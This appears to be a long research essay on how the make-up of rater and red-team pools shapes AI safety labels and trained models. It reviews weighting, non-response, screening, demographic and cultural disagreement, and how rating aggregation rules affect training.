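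Survey researchers routinely weight their samples. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a short course by Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), says that machine-learning researchers "typically don't" deal with unrepresentative samples. One obstacle is that large labelling projects collect only about three labels per item, too few to represent a population on any one item. Most InstructGPT comparisons had only one label.

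Anthropic couldn't have weighted its red team's attacks, because it couldn't link them to the anonymous survey. Even with that link, weighting wouldn't have worked for 18- to 24-year-olds, because none of the 115 people who answered the survey was in that age group. The formula would divide the group's share of the population by zero, and there would be no responses to weight. A survey team would normally merge the group with the 25- to 34-year-olds, which assumes that the two age groups write and judge alike. That assumption might be reasonable for judging bomb-making instructions, but it's much less reasonable for the slang a 19-year-old uses to ask about drugs.

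Only one of the survey's 115 respondents, or 0.87%, was Hispanic, while the 2020 US census put the Hispanic share of the population at 18.7%. Matching the census would therefore give that respondent a weight of about 21. The respondent would then have 18.7% of the total influence and stand for more than 60 million people, from Cuban Americans in Miami to Mexican Americans in Los Angeles, whether or not the respondent spoke any Spanish. If the other 114 shared the rest equally, the formula for effective contributors would give about 25. Weighting would correct the group's share of the total but make the result depend heavily on one person's habits.

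### What the missing survey answers could hide

Both problems concern the 115 red team members who answered the survey, but another 209 did not, which survey researchers call non-response. As *Health Estimate Differences Between Six Independent Web Surveys* (2023) explains, the bias this causes is small if most people respond or if the decision to respond has little to do with what the survey measures. Only 35% of the team responded, so the bias is small only if the second condition holds, and nobody can check that.

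In the survey, 94 respondents, or 82%, were White. The White share of the whole team could be anywhere from 29%, if none of the 209 members who didn't respond were White, to 94%, if all of them were. It is probably much closer to 82% than to 29%, but that is an assumption about the people who didn't respond.

None of the 115 people who answered the survey were under 25, but the team may have included some young adults. If the 115 were a random sample of the team, it probably had very few members under 25, since with even seven, a random sample would miss them all less than 5% of the time. If younger workers were more likely to skip the survey, there could have been many more. Missing demographic answers also make later weighting harder, as *TED-On* notes, because the developer doesn't know whose judgments to give more weight.

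Some of the team did not answer the survey, and the team was already self-selected because everyone in it had chosen to do this kind of work. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter give the example of a keen cyclist who is annoyed by cars parked in bike lanes. The cyclist may be more willing to label photographs of possible violations and also more likely to see a violation in them. The same could happen in red teaming if the people willing to spend hours reading abusive text were those it bothered least. They might give a mild rating to a reply that many users would find distressing.

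### How screening for agreement undoes a balanced pool

A screening test can make a rater pool unbalanced even when the applicants were balanced. Suppose 100 people over 60 and 100 people under 30 apply to be raters. They take a test that rewards agreement with the company's researchers, and 60 of the older applicants and 30 of the younger ones pass. The pool then has twice as many older raters as younger ones.

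These are the proportions from the weighting example, so counting each younger rater twice would restore the numerical balance between the age groups. But the younger people who passed are those who disagreed least with the researchers. Suppose the test depended entirely on one type of remark, which the researchers considered harmless, and that 40 of the older applicants and 70 of the younger ones failed because they considered it harmful. The remaining 90 people would all rate such remarks harmless, although 110 of the 200 applicants considered them harmful. Counting the younger raters twice would not change that result.

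No real test is this extreme, and OpenAI's screened raters were not unusually like-minded. But the example shows why age and nationality are not enough to describe a screened pool. Weighting would make the pool's demographics look more representative, but the dissenting views would still be missing.

Screening raters for agreement with a developer's staff can make sense if the developer wants them to extend its own judgment. Raters who disagree are then making errors, and the test is meant to remove them. Coyne objects to combining such a test with the claim that the raters reflect what the community thinks, which Coyne calls "self-defeat". Training raters until they all judge alike creates a similar conflict. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter list this training as a possible way to reduce selection bias, since it would then matter less who did the rating. They add that survey researchers have no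 interest in this method because they want to capture people's differences.

### Where a model differs from a survey

Surveys and model training call for different samples because a survey estimates a figure for a population, such as the share of adults without health insurance, while a model learns patterns from rated examples and applies them to unrated messages. In their course, Eckman and colleagues explain that surveys sample rare groups in proportion to their numbers, whereas machine-learning researchers oversample them. If 2% of a model's users write in a particular dialect, a proportional set of 1,000 training messages would contain 20 in that dialect, perhaps too few to learn from. A developer might do better with 200. In a test of the average across all users, those 200 messages would need to be weighted down to 2% of the result.

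The coverage formula therefore applies fully to testing but only partly to training. If testers leave out a group, they cannot measure L, the rate at which its members get safe answers. Leaving the group out of training, however, doesn't determine L. A model that has learned to recognise the danger of mixing alcohol with sedatives in any wording could give the left-out users safe answers 98% of the time, the same rate as everyone else. The bias would then be zero, however many users the pool had left out. Similarly, leaving out a group of raters doesn't change the training signal on questions where they would have chosen the same answers as the raters who took part.

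How far safe behaviour transfers in this way has to be tested, but a first test can be small. Suppose again that the left-out quarter of users get safe answers only 80% of the time. A random sample of 100 risky messages from those users would usually give a result within about 8 points of that figure, far enough from 98% to reveal the gap. Testing another 10,000 messages from users already covered would not reveal it.

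## Do people from different groups judge the same answer differently?

To find out how often a left-out group would have chosen differently, researchers need many people to judge the same answers. If two groups rate different answers, they might disagree only because the answers differ. Each item usually gets only a handful of labels, which is too few for this comparison.

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) took 350 short conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply, and had 123 raters in the United States judge the chatbot's last reply in every one. The researchers planned for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, formed by combining three generations with four ethnic categories (Asian, Black, Latine and White), but they fell short of this, and nearly half of the raters came from the youngest generation. Each rater answered 16 questions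 about harmful content, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a reply counted as unsafe for that rater if any answer was "yes". For a second set of 990 conversations, 173 raters in the United States and India each judged a part, which gave 60 to 70 judgments per conversation.

The researchers discarded the work of 19 of the 123 raters, some because they had worked suspiciously fast and others because they had given every conversation the same label. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), which analyses the same data, also lists unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as a warning sign. Using disagreement this way could remove sincere dissenters along with careless workers, although the researchers inspected each suspicious case by hand before excluding anyone. The 19 came from every ethnic group in the pool except Latine,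 and 14 were men.

The remaining 104 raters called just over 60% of the replies safe and 33% unsafe, and were unsure about the rest. Google's safety experts had labelled the same 350 conversations and disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of them. The expert said unsafe and the majority said safe in 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened in only 4%. A screening test based on these experts' labels would have favoured unusually strict raters.

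Homan and colleagues combined the two sets, which gave them 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. They used a statistical model to estimate how strict each rater was and how risky each conversation seemed overall, and then tested whether a rater's group made a further difference. Race and gender had no clear effect on their own, but some combinations of the two did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to find a problem, whereas East Asian women's odds of calling a conversation unsafe were less than half those of White men. If a developer recorded both groups as "Asian", much of this difference would probably cancel out. Many of the South Asian raters may have lived in India, so the result could reflect country as much as ethnicity.

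Age also had a strong effect in this analysis, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. According to the text, older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, but according to a graph caption, "unsafe" ratings fell with age.

### Do the members of a group agree with one another?

Two groups can each call a third of the replies unsafe and still object to different ones, so comparing averages is not enough. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, therefore compared how well the members of a group agree with one another and how well they agree with everyone else. Their main measure of agreement allows for luck:

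agreement = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

Dividing the agreement within a group by the agreement between its members and outsiders gives what they call the group association index.

Suppose Ana and Ben belong to a group, Carl and Dora don't, and all four rate the same 100 replies, each calling half of them unsafe. Two people choosing at random would disagree on about 50 replies. If Ana and Ben disagree on 20, the agreement within their group is 1 − 20/50 = 0.6. If they disagree with Carl and Dora on 30 replies on average, the agreement with outsiders is 1 − 30/50 = 0.4, and the index is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If Ana and Ben also disagreed with each other on 30 replies, the index would be 1, because they would disagree with each other as often as with outsiders. An index below 1 means that members agree more with outsiders than with one another, perhaps because the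 group label covers people who have little in common.

To see whether a result could be luck, the researchers shuffled the raters' demographic details many times and counted how often a random group produced an equally extreme value. Anyone who tests enough groups will find some apparent differences this way, so they also reported which results survived a correction for the number of tests. In the 350 US conversations, six groups had an index that stood out before the correction:

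| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with outsiders | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| All Latine raters | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| Black women | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

White men were the only group whose index remained significant after the correction, though Latine women's unusually high agreement with outsiders did too. Neither age nor gender showed any association on its own. White men were more lenient, choosing "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, compared with about two to one among all raters. But there were only nine of them, and the effect was small. If two raters would disagree on 50 conversations in 100 by chance, agreement of 0.218 means that two White men would disagree on about 39, and agreement of 0.173 means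 that a White man and an outsider would disagree on about 41.

Prabhakaran and colleagues ran the same analysis on 4,554 social media comments that 4,309 people in 21 countries had rated for offensiveness. Raters aged 18 to 30 had an index above 1 that remained significant after the correction, as did raters from North America, Western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa. The characteristics that matter evidently depend on the task and on who is in the pool, so a developer can't conclude from one study of American raters that age is unimportant everywhere.

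### How much does a rater's group explain?

If two White men disagree almost as often as a White man and a rater from any other group, knowing a rater's group tells a developer little about how that rater will judge. Other research supports this objection to relying on demographic balance. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes the demographic signal in the DICES data as weak, probably because judgments of harm are complex. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) analysed labels of sexism in tweets and found that differences between the tweets accounted for 92% of the variance. Demographic characteristics and unexplained error together accounted for the other 8%. The labels did not differ significantly between men and women or between age groups.

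A pool with the right number of people from each group could therefore still lack the individuals who would object to an answer. People's habits and moral values may predict their safety labels better than demographic categories do. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, cite several recent studies that found this, but add that collecting such information is expensive.

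Two groups can disagree sharply on a few items even when group membership explains little of the variance in ratings, because a share of variance is an average over every item. Suppose two groups of equal size judge 100 conversations. They respond identically to 95 of them, but on each of the other five, 30% of one group and 70% of the other would call the reply unsafe. The average gap over all 100 conversations is only 2 percentage points, and the raters' group explains less than 1% of the variation in their judgments. On those five conversations, though, a majority vote would give opposite results depending on which group made up most of the pool.

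In the research on tweets, demographics explained little of the overall variance, but some groups may still have differed greatly. The odds that a rater from Africa would label a tweet sexist were only 0.06 times those of the comparison group. If the comparison group were evenly split on a tweet, a rater from Africa would have about a 6% chance of labeling it sexist. An estimate this extreme may rest on few people.

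Homan and colleagues give an example from the DICES conversations. A user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully answered that it would be there when the user got back. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called the reply unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Usually, only three people rate each item. A majority of three randomly chosen Black raters would call this reply unsafe about 78% of the time, compared with about 30% for three randomly chosen White raters.

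The researchers picked this conversation as an illustration, and among 350 conversations chance alone would produce some gaps that large between groups of about two dozen people. The history of lynching in the United States makes a real difference much more plausible here than for an arbitrary conversation. Even so, nearly a third of the Black raters did not call the reply unsafe, so adding one Black rater to a pool would not reliably have added the objection.

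### What nationality and culture add

Both sides of this dispute rely mainly on age, gender and ethnicity, often within one country. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo asked whether the values of a rater's culture matter too. They searched 1,062 candidates for safety datasets that recorded both demographic and geographic information about each rater, and found only eight. They then assigned raters to cultural zones on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which uses answers to the World Values Survey to place countries on two scales. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from valuing survival and security to valuing self-expression.

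Their basic model treated a rating as the sum of an overall average, the rater's general strictness, the item's general severity and random error. They then checked whether information about the rater's group improved the fit. Demographics improved it in six of the eight datasets, and adding cultural zones to demographics improved it further in six. But adding cultural zones reduced the unexplained differences in strictness between raters by only 4.6% on average. Half of that average comes from one dataset, in which people rated images for stereotypes. Without that dataset, the average reduction would be about 2.7%.

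So culture is a detectable but weak predictor of how strict a person will be. This calculation would miss differences between cultures that are equally strict overall but object to different things, so the researchers also looked for individual items that divided cultures. They split the map into four quadrants and estimated the probability that most people in each quadrant would find a given item unsafe. They called an item culturally sensitive if exactly one quadrant was more likely than not to be the only one that found it unsafe. One example is a comment asking how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church would take "to wise up". All five raters from countries with traditional but self-expressive values considered it offensive, and none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did.

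In the four datasets with the most usable items, between 11% and 14% of items qualified as sensitive. One of these datasets was DICES, where 130 of the 990 conversations were sensitive. For 107 of those 130, only raters from countries with traditional, survival-oriented values found the conversation unsafe. A pool without those raters would probably have labelled these conversations safe.

Some of these items are probably just borderline. The method requires only three ratings from a quadrant. If three people from each of two quadrants rated an item, and each had a 50% chance of calling it unsafe, the item would count as "culturally sensitive" about 22% of the time by luck alone. Under a stricter threshold, the share of sensitive items fell from roughly 10% to about 3%. For a developer with a million safety examples, a few per cent is still tens of thousands of examples, but most items would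 get the same label from every quadrant.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, examined how much the choice of participants changes which model ranks highest. They recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries, most of whom then talked to the study's 21 language models about subjects they chose themselves. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a sliding scale from "terrible" to "perfect".

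The models date from 2023, so the ranking is now of interest only for its instability. Compared with the ranking from all participants, PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, the smallest Llama 2 model fell seven in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Part of this variation is probably due to chance. The order of the top ten models varied a great deal between random samples of 100 people, and some of the regional groups cannot have been much larger than that.

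The participants also wrote their own messages, so changing the raters changed the topics too. For example, women and non-binary people talked about gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did. Topics mattered because one model did well on controversial subjects but badly in ordinary conversation. Some people with different backgrounds sent nearly identical messages, including seven religious and seven non-religious participants who asked whether God exists, but they still disagreed about the answers. Their disagreement is better evidence of differences in judgment than the regional rankings, though it comes from a small number of messages.

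In a further experiment, Kirk and colleagues simulated letting 100 people choose the model for everyone else. When the 100 were White Americans rather than a representative sample, the US population as a whole seemed to do at least as well, but non-White people did worse. No model suited everybody, and the most popular one won only 45% of the time when Americans saw it beside three others.

PRISM measured what people liked, which can differ from what is safe. For instance, refusals lowered a model's rating. Similarly, a user who wants to hear that one beer with sleeping pills is fine may dislike being warned that it isn't.

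### Misread instructions, unclear rules and different values

Raters can also disagree because some of them misunderstood the task. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to separate such errors from real differences in values, using the 350 DICES conversations. They described each conversation by a list of features, such as whether the user asked for advice or the model changed the subject. For each rater, they searched for simple rules of the form "unsafe if the conversation has all of these features" that reproduced that person's labels. Comparing these with the rules that best fitted the experts' labels showed where a rater's standard differed from the experts'.

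Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, even though they had been instructed to judge only the model's reply, which was safe. A rater who made this mistake with the question about beer and sleeping pills would mark even a perfect warning as unsafe. Clearer instructions might reduce such errors, but recruiting a more diverse pool does not.

Other raters objected when the model changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts considered these replies safe. Oesterling and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the policy, which was unclear about whether deflecting was good enough. Rewriting the instructions could settle this, but they point out that the developer would have to decide whose view of an adequate reply to adopt.

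The researchers also derived rules from the majority vote within each demographic group. In one conversation, the user argued that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot responded kindly before changing the subject to Mount Everest. Most millennial raters found this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated raters considered this unsafe medical advice, but those with a high school education or less did not. These disagreements could reflect different values, but the one about tea may be partly about medical facts.

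The analysis shows that all three kinds of disagreement occur, but not how common each is. This gap is important for anyone using DICES to decide whom to recruit, because a difference in how two groups read the instructions would look the same in the ratings as a difference in what they value. The analysis also seems to include the 19 raters whose work Aroyo and colleagues had discarded, which may have inflated the number of misunderstandings.

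### Does it matter who does the red teaming?

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tested how people's backgrounds affect both how they attack a model and how they judge the results. The 225 red teamers held 8,360 conversations in English with a Google DeepMind model in January 2024. Each conversation came with instructions on which safety rule to make the model break, how aggressive to be and what kind of use to imitate. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also included a group to target, such as Black women. Members of the targeted group carried out half of these attacks, and other red teamers carried out the rest.

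Two people then judged whether the model had broken the rule and explained why. For rules on hate speech and stereotypes, they normally belonged to the targeted group, and for medical rules they were medical professionals. If their ratings were at least two points apart on a four-point scale, a third person read their explanations and gave another judgment. To measure the effect of matching raters to the targeted group, the researchers also collected judgments from people outside it.

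Members of the targeted group found a violation in 50% of the hate speech conversations, and outsiders in 41%. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. Only 17% of the conversations were judged by both members and outsiders, so differences between the conversations may account for some of the gap. In their written explanations, members more often objected to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes, whereas outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model didn't challenge a user's offensive remark.

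Matching the attackers made no significant difference to how often the attacks succeeded, but the instructions had a large effect on what people tested. In samples of conversations sorted by theme, about 25% of the researchers' conversations fell into a cluster on gender and racial bias, compared with 4% of those from Anthropic's 2022 red team, which had chosen its own topics. The shares for medicine and wellness were 14% and 4%. A developer worried about dangerous medical answers could evidently get many more tests of them by asking its existing testers.

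But a developer can only ask for tests of dangers it already knows about. Local red teamers may be more useful for finding others. Before a challenge run by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) in late 2024, participants helped list the three main bias concerns in each of nine Asian countries, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* reports that experts from those countries then produced more than 1,000 successful prompts against four language models. The models, all since superseded, gave offensive answers in English and eight Asian languages, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Landmark Singapore study flags racial, cultural, gender biases in AI models*.

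Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Going PLACES*, worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two regions of India, avoiding capitals and the largest cities. More than 500 participants, mostly students, spent up to 12 weeks looking for failures in image generators. They submitted 26,139 images they considered harmful, along with the prompts that produced them.

Many of the participants' objections did not fit the standard categories of violence, hate, sexual content and stereotypes. Participants in India reported images of people entering a temple in sandals and of a man offering tulsi leaves to an idol of Ganesh, both violations of religious custom. A request for Indian children greeting their elders respectfully produced a child shaking hands, but the participant expected the child to touch the elder's feet. In a workshop, some Nigerian participants flagged a picture of a cat's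 eye because of cats' association with witchcraft. When someone in Ghana asked for a surgeon from the Ewe ethnic group performing heart surgery, the program drew a White man operating on a sheep, apparently because "ewe" is also the English word for a female sheep. A tester who had never heard of the Ewe would have had no reason to look for this error.

Only 83 prompts also appeared in the data from an earlier online challenge, where an estimated 57% of the participants came from North America. The participants' origins don't fully explain this small overlap. Rastogi and colleagues also ran training sessions, urged people to draw on local life and showed supervisors examples of original and repetitive prompts, and no comparison group of outsiders received the same encouragement. The earlier prompts mentioned something specific to a culture more often than the new ones (74% against 58%), although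 these references were less varied and leaned towards art. Some reports, such as those of badly drawn regional dishes, also concern accuracy or respect more than safety in the usual sense.

The findings are compatible with the lack of an effect in STAR. Attackers in that study were given a rule to break and a group to target, and the researchers counted successes. A red teamer's background may matter more for noticing an unfamiliar kind of harm than for exposing a familiar one. No experiment has tested this directly with chatbots by giving local people and outsiders the same freedom to choose what to look for and comparing what they find.

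Asking people to look for material that offends their own community can also distress them. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes the psychological effects of red teaming as underexplored. In Punjab, Rastogi and colleagues paid for a counsellor, and about 39% of the students used the service.

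## Does a different rater pool produce a different model?

Groups of raters can disagree about an answer without users noticing, because training combines thousands of ratings and some of the differences may cancel out. Researchers can test how much the disagreement affects a model by training copies of it on different groups' ratings and comparing the results.

Early experiments of this kind used classifiers, models that label text instead of writing it. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal (2022) sorted American raters into three pools by self-described identity. Each pool labelled the same online comments for toxicity, and Goyal trained a model on each pool's labels and compared the models' scores. Raters' identities significantly affected how they labelled comments about identity groups. In *Whose Preferences?* (2024), a study of content moderation, people judged how a moderator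 should treat one sentence relative to another. Models trained on different demographic groups' judgments differed in accuracy on the same test set.

### Training on one group's ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, did something similar with models that write answers. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and asked each to rate five short exchanges from a set of 1,761. In each exchange, a user raised a topic related to gender and a model replied. The researchers had sometimes told the model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as someone empathetic or someone who believes in patriarchy, so the replies varied widely.

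Participants gave 27,375 ratings, scoring each reply for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. Emotional awareness meant correctly identifying the user's emotions and taking them into account. Conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating for it were 27% higher than liberals', and Black raters' odds were 44% higher than White raters'.

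The researchers then trained seven "uncensored" models, versions meant to answer requests that ordinary chatbots would refuse. The models had between 1 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). For example, the researchers used DPO to train one copy of each model on women's ratings and another on the same number of men's ratings. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the toxicity of the resulting answers from 0 to 1 and classified each answer as emotionally aware or not.

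Averaged over the seven models, training on ratings from liberals instead of conservatives increased emotional awareness by about 5 percentage points. Training on ratings from White instead of Black raters had nearly the same effect. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by about 3.4 points on a 100-point scale. The effects appeared only in the quality that people had rated. For example, the models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ detectably in emotional awareness.

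In all three comparisons, the group that had judged the original replies more harshly produced the model with the better score. A general difference in strictness is not enough to explain this, because DPO learns only which of two replies is better. If one group gave every reply an extra point, the order of the replies would stay the same, and so would the training pairs. Either the groups also ranked some replies differently, or one group's ratings separated good replies from bad ones less clearly, or the gap is partly luck.

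### How much of the difference comes from the groups?

Chance is a bigger concern when comparing Black and White participants than when comparing women and men. The study had only 138 Black participants, so the model trained on their ratings of emotional awareness used at most 690 ratings, and the model trained on White participants' ratings used the same number. Participants received their exchanges at random. If the draw was roughly even, only about a third of the exchanges in one group's data would also have appeared in the other's, so part of the gap between the two models may come from which exchanges each group happened to receive. Repeating the comparison on seven models doesn't remove this problem, because all seven were trained on the same two sets of ratings. The comparison of women and men is more reliable because each group had about 2,500 ratings and most exchanges would have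 appeared in both sets.

Nationality may also have affected the comparison by ethnicity. Most of the Black participants probably lived in the United States, while many of the White participants lived in Germany and read machine-translated exchanges.

Members of each group also disagreed a good deal with one another. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance agreement. Alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters, so two conservatives disagreed about two-thirds as much as chance would predict. A different group of 138 Black participants might therefore have produced a noticeably different model.

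The researchers could check how much this matters by splitting their participants into two random halves, training a model on each, and measuring how much the models differed. If these models typically differed by 3 points, a 5-point gap between models trained on White and Black raters' feedback would mean little. If they typically differed by half a point, the same gap would be good evidence of a real effect.

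Using GPT-4o-mini to score the answers raises a different problem, because its scores reflect a particular standard of emotional awareness. Black participants rated the original replies as more emotionally aware than White participants did, so the two groups may have different standards. A model trained on Black participants' ratings could write answers that they would find emotionally aware but that GPT-4o-mini would score low. In that case, the trained model's lower score would not show that it is worse.

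Ali and colleagues checked the judge, GPT-4o-mini, by having two experts assess 50 answers. The experts agreed with it 85% of the time on average. This is reasonable evidence that the judge wasn't scoring at random, but it can't show whether the judge and the experts shared a standard that suited one group better.

The subject matter also limits how widely the results apply. Keeping to gender meant that everyone judged the same kind of material, but women and men, or liberals and conservatives, might be especially likely to disagree about gender. The same groups might produce nearly identical models if they rated answers about mixing medicines. Starting from uncensored models probably also made the effects larger, since a developer's finished model has usually learned its safety rules from several other sources.

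### What happens to a minority's objection

A developer who recruits a mixed pool still has to combine its ratings. Each exchange in this study had about three raters, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases. Majority voting is a common way to settle such disagreements, but it hides minority views more than one might expect.

Suppose that 20% of a pool sees a harm in answer A and therefore prefers answer B, while the other 80% prefers A. If three randomly chosen raters vote, the objection wins when two or all three of them share it:

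3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

A view held by one-fifth of the pool wins about 10% of votes with three raters per item, and only 5.8% with five. Hiring more raters makes the result worse for the minority, because the vote more reliably reflects the majority's view.

The stricter rule of keeping only unanimous items is harsher still. All three raters would miss the harm 51.2% of the time and all three would see it 0.8% of the time, and the developer would discard the remaining 48%. Of the items that survived, only 1.5% would record the objection. The formula that relates reward scores to choices gives the lead that a reward model would learn for answer A in each case:

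| Rule for combining ratings | Share of labels that record the harm | Lead of answer A |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 20% | 1.4 points |
| Majority of three | 10.4% | 2.2 points |
| Majority of five | 5.8% | 2.8 points |
| Unanimous items only, three raters | 1.5% | 4.2 points |

Recruiting more people from the minority helps less than it should under majority voting. If a developer doubled the share of raters who see the harm, from 10% to 20%, those raters would win 10.4% of three-person votes instead of 2.8%, and would still lose about nine times out of ten.

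Keeping every rating preserves the minority's objection, but training still pushes the model towards answer A, though less strongly. Protecting the minority in such a case would require a different training objective, such as one that gives priority to the worst-off group.

Ali and colleagues tested five rules on their toxicity ratings. Each figure is the reduction in toxicity, on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with the same models before training:

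| Rule | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater chosen at random | 0.146 |
| Unanimous items only | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating was about 53% more effective than majority voting and six times as effective as keeping only unanimous items. The researchers concluded that disagreement among raters is useful information and that majority voting and consensus suppress minority perspectives.

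Part of this may simply reflect the amount of training data. If raters disagreed on 85% of the exchanges, only about 260 of the 1,761 had unanimous ratings, compared with 5,475 individual ratings in the full set. The consensus rule leaves fewer examples, as acknowledged in the paper's supplement. This experiment can't show whether unanimous items train a model poorly or there were just too few of them. A fair test would use the same number of examples for every rule.

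Averaging and majority voting both produce one label per exchange, so data volume doesn't explain why averaging did so much better. The five-point scale may be the reason. Three raters can easily give three different ratings, and the researchers broke such ties at random, which would explain why majority voting did hardly better than picking one rater at random. Averaging also takes account of how strongly raters feel. If one rater strongly agrees that a reply is toxic (5) and two disagree (2), the majority label is 2, but the average is 3, or neutral.

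Averaging would help even if minority views played no part. If all three raters held the same opinion and their ratings differed only because they were tired or careless, their errors would partly cancel in the average, and the model would learn from better labels. The experiment is good evidence for keeping or averaging ratings, but it doesn't show that the benefit came from groups whose views a majority vote would have suppressed. Comparing how often each rule overruled each group would help show whether it did.

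Technical choices made a larger difference in this study than the choice of raters. Switching from majority voting to keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 8.4 points, while switching from men's ratings to women's lowered it by 3.4. The training method had an even larger effect. When the researchers trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 15.9 points. Group Relative Policy Optimization, which scores several of the model's own answers and favours those that beat the average, lowered it by only 2 points. A developer that diversified its rater pool but kept an unsuitable training method could see little benefit.

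### Is a group better off with a model trained on its own ratings?

Ali and colleagues measured how the models behaved in general. They did not test whether the model trained on Black raters' ratings served Black users better, or whether the model trained on conservatives' ratings served conservative users better. The answer could reverse what their results mean in practice.

Suppose White users would consider 70% of the White-trained model's answers emotionally aware and 65% of the Black-trained model's, while Black users would say 66% and 72%. A judge that shared White users' standard would report a five-point advantage for the White-trained model, even though Black users would be worse off with it. If both groups instead preferred the White-trained model, its training data would have been better for everyone. The published scores are consistent with both cases. A developer who read them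 as a ranking might conclude that it should hire fewer Black and conservative raters, which in the first case would harm the people it was consulting less. Distinguishing the two cases would require members of both groups to judge both models.

Nobody appears to have run this test with safety ratings, but research from 2026 covers parts of it. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, trained four small models separately for 13 groups of Americans, such as Democrats, women and people on low incomes. They turned questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys into chatbot queries and trained each model to prefer its group's most common answer. For groups they compared with each other, such as Democrats and Republicans, they used the same questions and the same number of training pairs, which keeps differences in questions or amount of data from affecting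 the comparison.

On new questions where the groups' most common answers differed, models trained with DPO chose their own group's answer 40.6% of the time and another group's 28.0% of the time. Before training, both figures were 29.1%. So a model can learn one group's views and apply them to new questions, and it can also fit other groups slightly worse after training.

Training on equal amounts of data from each group helped some groups more than others. The models fitted Democrats better than Republicans from the start, and training roughly doubled the gap. Women gained about three times as much as men. Even a perfectly balanced rater pool could therefore produce a model that suits some groups better than others.

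The training also affected behaviour that the survey answers did not directly concern. The researchers showed the models online posts about personal conflicts in which other readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Republican-trained models became less affirming towards these writers in all four cases, and Democrat-trained models became more affirming in three of the four. The posts gave little or no hint of the writers' politics, so the models were not adapting to individual writers' views.

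These differences are probably larger than ordinary ratings would produce, because Zhao and colleagues left out questions on which all the compared groups gave the same most common answer and ignored disagreement within each group. They also trained each version only once and acknowledged that they did not compare these groups with randomly formed ones.

Models trained on data from different countries differed much less than the countries did. For *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn survey answers from 100 people in each of 20 countries into about 500,000 requests for advice, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. They trained separate models for five of the countries using direct preference optimization (DPO). On nine cultural dimensions, such as attitudes to hierarchy and competition, the models retained only about 18% of the variation between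 the countries. Training the models to imitate the preferred replies instead raised this to 30%, so part of the loss came from the training method and not from the data.

The differences were still large enough for people to notice. Participants in India, Brazil and Japan saw replies from the model trained for their country and from the untrained version, and chose the one more typical of national values. They chose the trained model's reply 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where the result could be chance. But Agarwal and colleagues had selected the questions on which the two models' automated scores differed most, and no participant saw a model trained for another country. The result shows that training moved the models in the right direction, but not that Indian users would prefer the Indian model to the Japanese one.

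*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing models on the people who had supplied the ratings. It brought back 530 participants from the PRISM study two years after they had rated chatbots. The participants talked to three models without knowing which was which: an untrained model, a model trained on everybody's ratings, and a model that also adapted to each person's own past ratings. On a 100-point scale, they rated the model trained on everybody's ratings 4.3 points above the untrained one and the personalised model 5.8 points above it, so about three-quarters of the improvement came without personalisation.

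This suggests that people may not need a model trained on their own ratings, but the make-up of a pool could still matter. The shared training data came from people born in 75 countries and included each participant's own ratings. Someone left out of a narrow pool entirely might fare much worse. The study also looked at individuals rather than groups, and at general conversation rather than safety.

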